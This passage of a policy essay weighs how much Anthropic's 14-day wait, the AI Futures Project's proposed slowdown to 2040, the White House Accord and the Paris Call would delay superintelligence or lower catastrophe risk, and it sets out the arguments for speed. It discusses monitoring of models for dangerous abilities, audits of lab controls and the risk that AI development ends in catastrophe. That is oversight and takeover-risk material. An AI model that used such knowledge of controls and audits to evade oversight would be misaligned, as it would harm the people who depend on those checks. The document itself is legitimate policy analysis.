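The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates. Its last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the group's model.

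| Wait before using a new model in AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Waits add up over several generations of models, but the total delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if the dangerous stage took six more generations of models, which he considers optimistic, and research stopped completely during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

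A short delay can still reduce the danger. In Gan's scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, a pause of 2 to 3 days by all labs at the start would lower that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. The timing of one company's delay would lower it by less, but this estimate leaves out the extra safety work. Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring. If their work succeeds, it could matter far more than the date of the training run.

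Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October securities filing, before its stock market listing. The filing makes the delay more credible, since false statements to investors carry legal risks, but it also means part of November's announcement was already public. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the 14-day rule, if they were free to report what they found.

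### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. Its July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* reports. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret. AI companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so outsiders could check their work.

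The forecasters think making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. They estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer slowdown therefore requires an international agreement. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

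Gan also summarises four ways the group has listed to pace a leading developer. The developer could stop all research and use its computing power only to serve customers. It could reserve at least 70 percent of that power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving little to make models more capable. It could wait until its models are at least nine months old before using them for AI research, a wait about 20 times as long as Anthropic's. Or outside assessors could cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1 percent a month.

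Such a cap would be far too loose for a slowdown lasting until 2040. A company that ran a 1 percent risk every month for the 13 years from 2027 would have a 79 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of a long delay depends on which systems remain in use and how much safety research achieves. The first system in Gan's scenario has a hazard of 0.002 a month. Keeping it in use for 13 years would carry a 27 percent risk if safety research achieved nothing, but only about 2 percent if research stayed as productive as Gan assumes.

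The plan also has to prevent a secret project from overtaking the public ones. Its transparency rules would help with this and let safety researchers learn from every company's mistakes. Both benefits depend on governments being able to verify compliance for more than a decade.

### Agreements about oversight

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* (2026), which quotes the accord's main commitments, each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

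The accord does not directly slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's racing model, the accord would not slow the labs because each would still gain as much from speed. Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs work harder on safety. But even if every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe from racing would fall only from 75 percent to 54 percent. If the labs also coordinated their pace, it would be about 4 percent.

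The accord may do more for learning. Auditors could discover that a company's controls do not work before a disaster reveals it. But they will assess whether the controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so results will be hard to compare between companies. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and society can learn from the results only if they become public.

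The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

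The Paris Call doesn't slow training, release or use either. Shared alerts are its most useful part, because a near miss at one company is evidence about similar systems elsewhere, and companies otherwise have little reason to publicise their failures. Neither agreement restricts development, so a company could still build a type of system that an alert had shown to be dangerous.

### The case for moving faster

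Some people expect society to learn more from using AI than from waiting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that developers should release successively more powerful systems, so that people can adapt and correct mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. Like Gans's case for early use, this argument assumes that real use reveals harms that tests miss and that society can still change course afterwards. But Altman also wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest to reach human-level AI soon and then advance slowly, because the slower pace would leave more time to solve safety problems.

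Others think the danger is small or distant. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern in Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement, and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the subject a "hype train". In the central model, their view would correspond to a low initial belief that the technology is harmful. If that belief is 1 percent, the planner finishes the rollout by year 9 instead of year 43.

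Governments have a different reason to hurry. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that in September Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump's reasoning assumes, as Tan's model does, that a rival will go ahead whatever one does. Amodei shares some of this concern and rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project assumes instead that a visible pause could persuade China to negotiate, which nobody has yet tested.

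The strongest moral argument for speed is that people die while waiting for the technology's benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths. Amodei makes a similar point about his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument holds only if the benefits arrive soon after the technology and safety research during a delay would achieve too little to make up for the deaths.

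Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a delay of 2 to 3 days would allow roughly 425,000 deaths. It would save more lives than that if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.005 percentage points. A delay of a month would have to lower the risk by about 0.06 points.

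If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, waiting until 2040 would lead to about 740 million more deaths, and the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 9 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts the risk at 75 percent could easily believe that 12 years of research would achieve this, but anyone who accepts the survey median of 10 percent would have to believe that research could remove almost all of the danger, unless they also count the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from being born.
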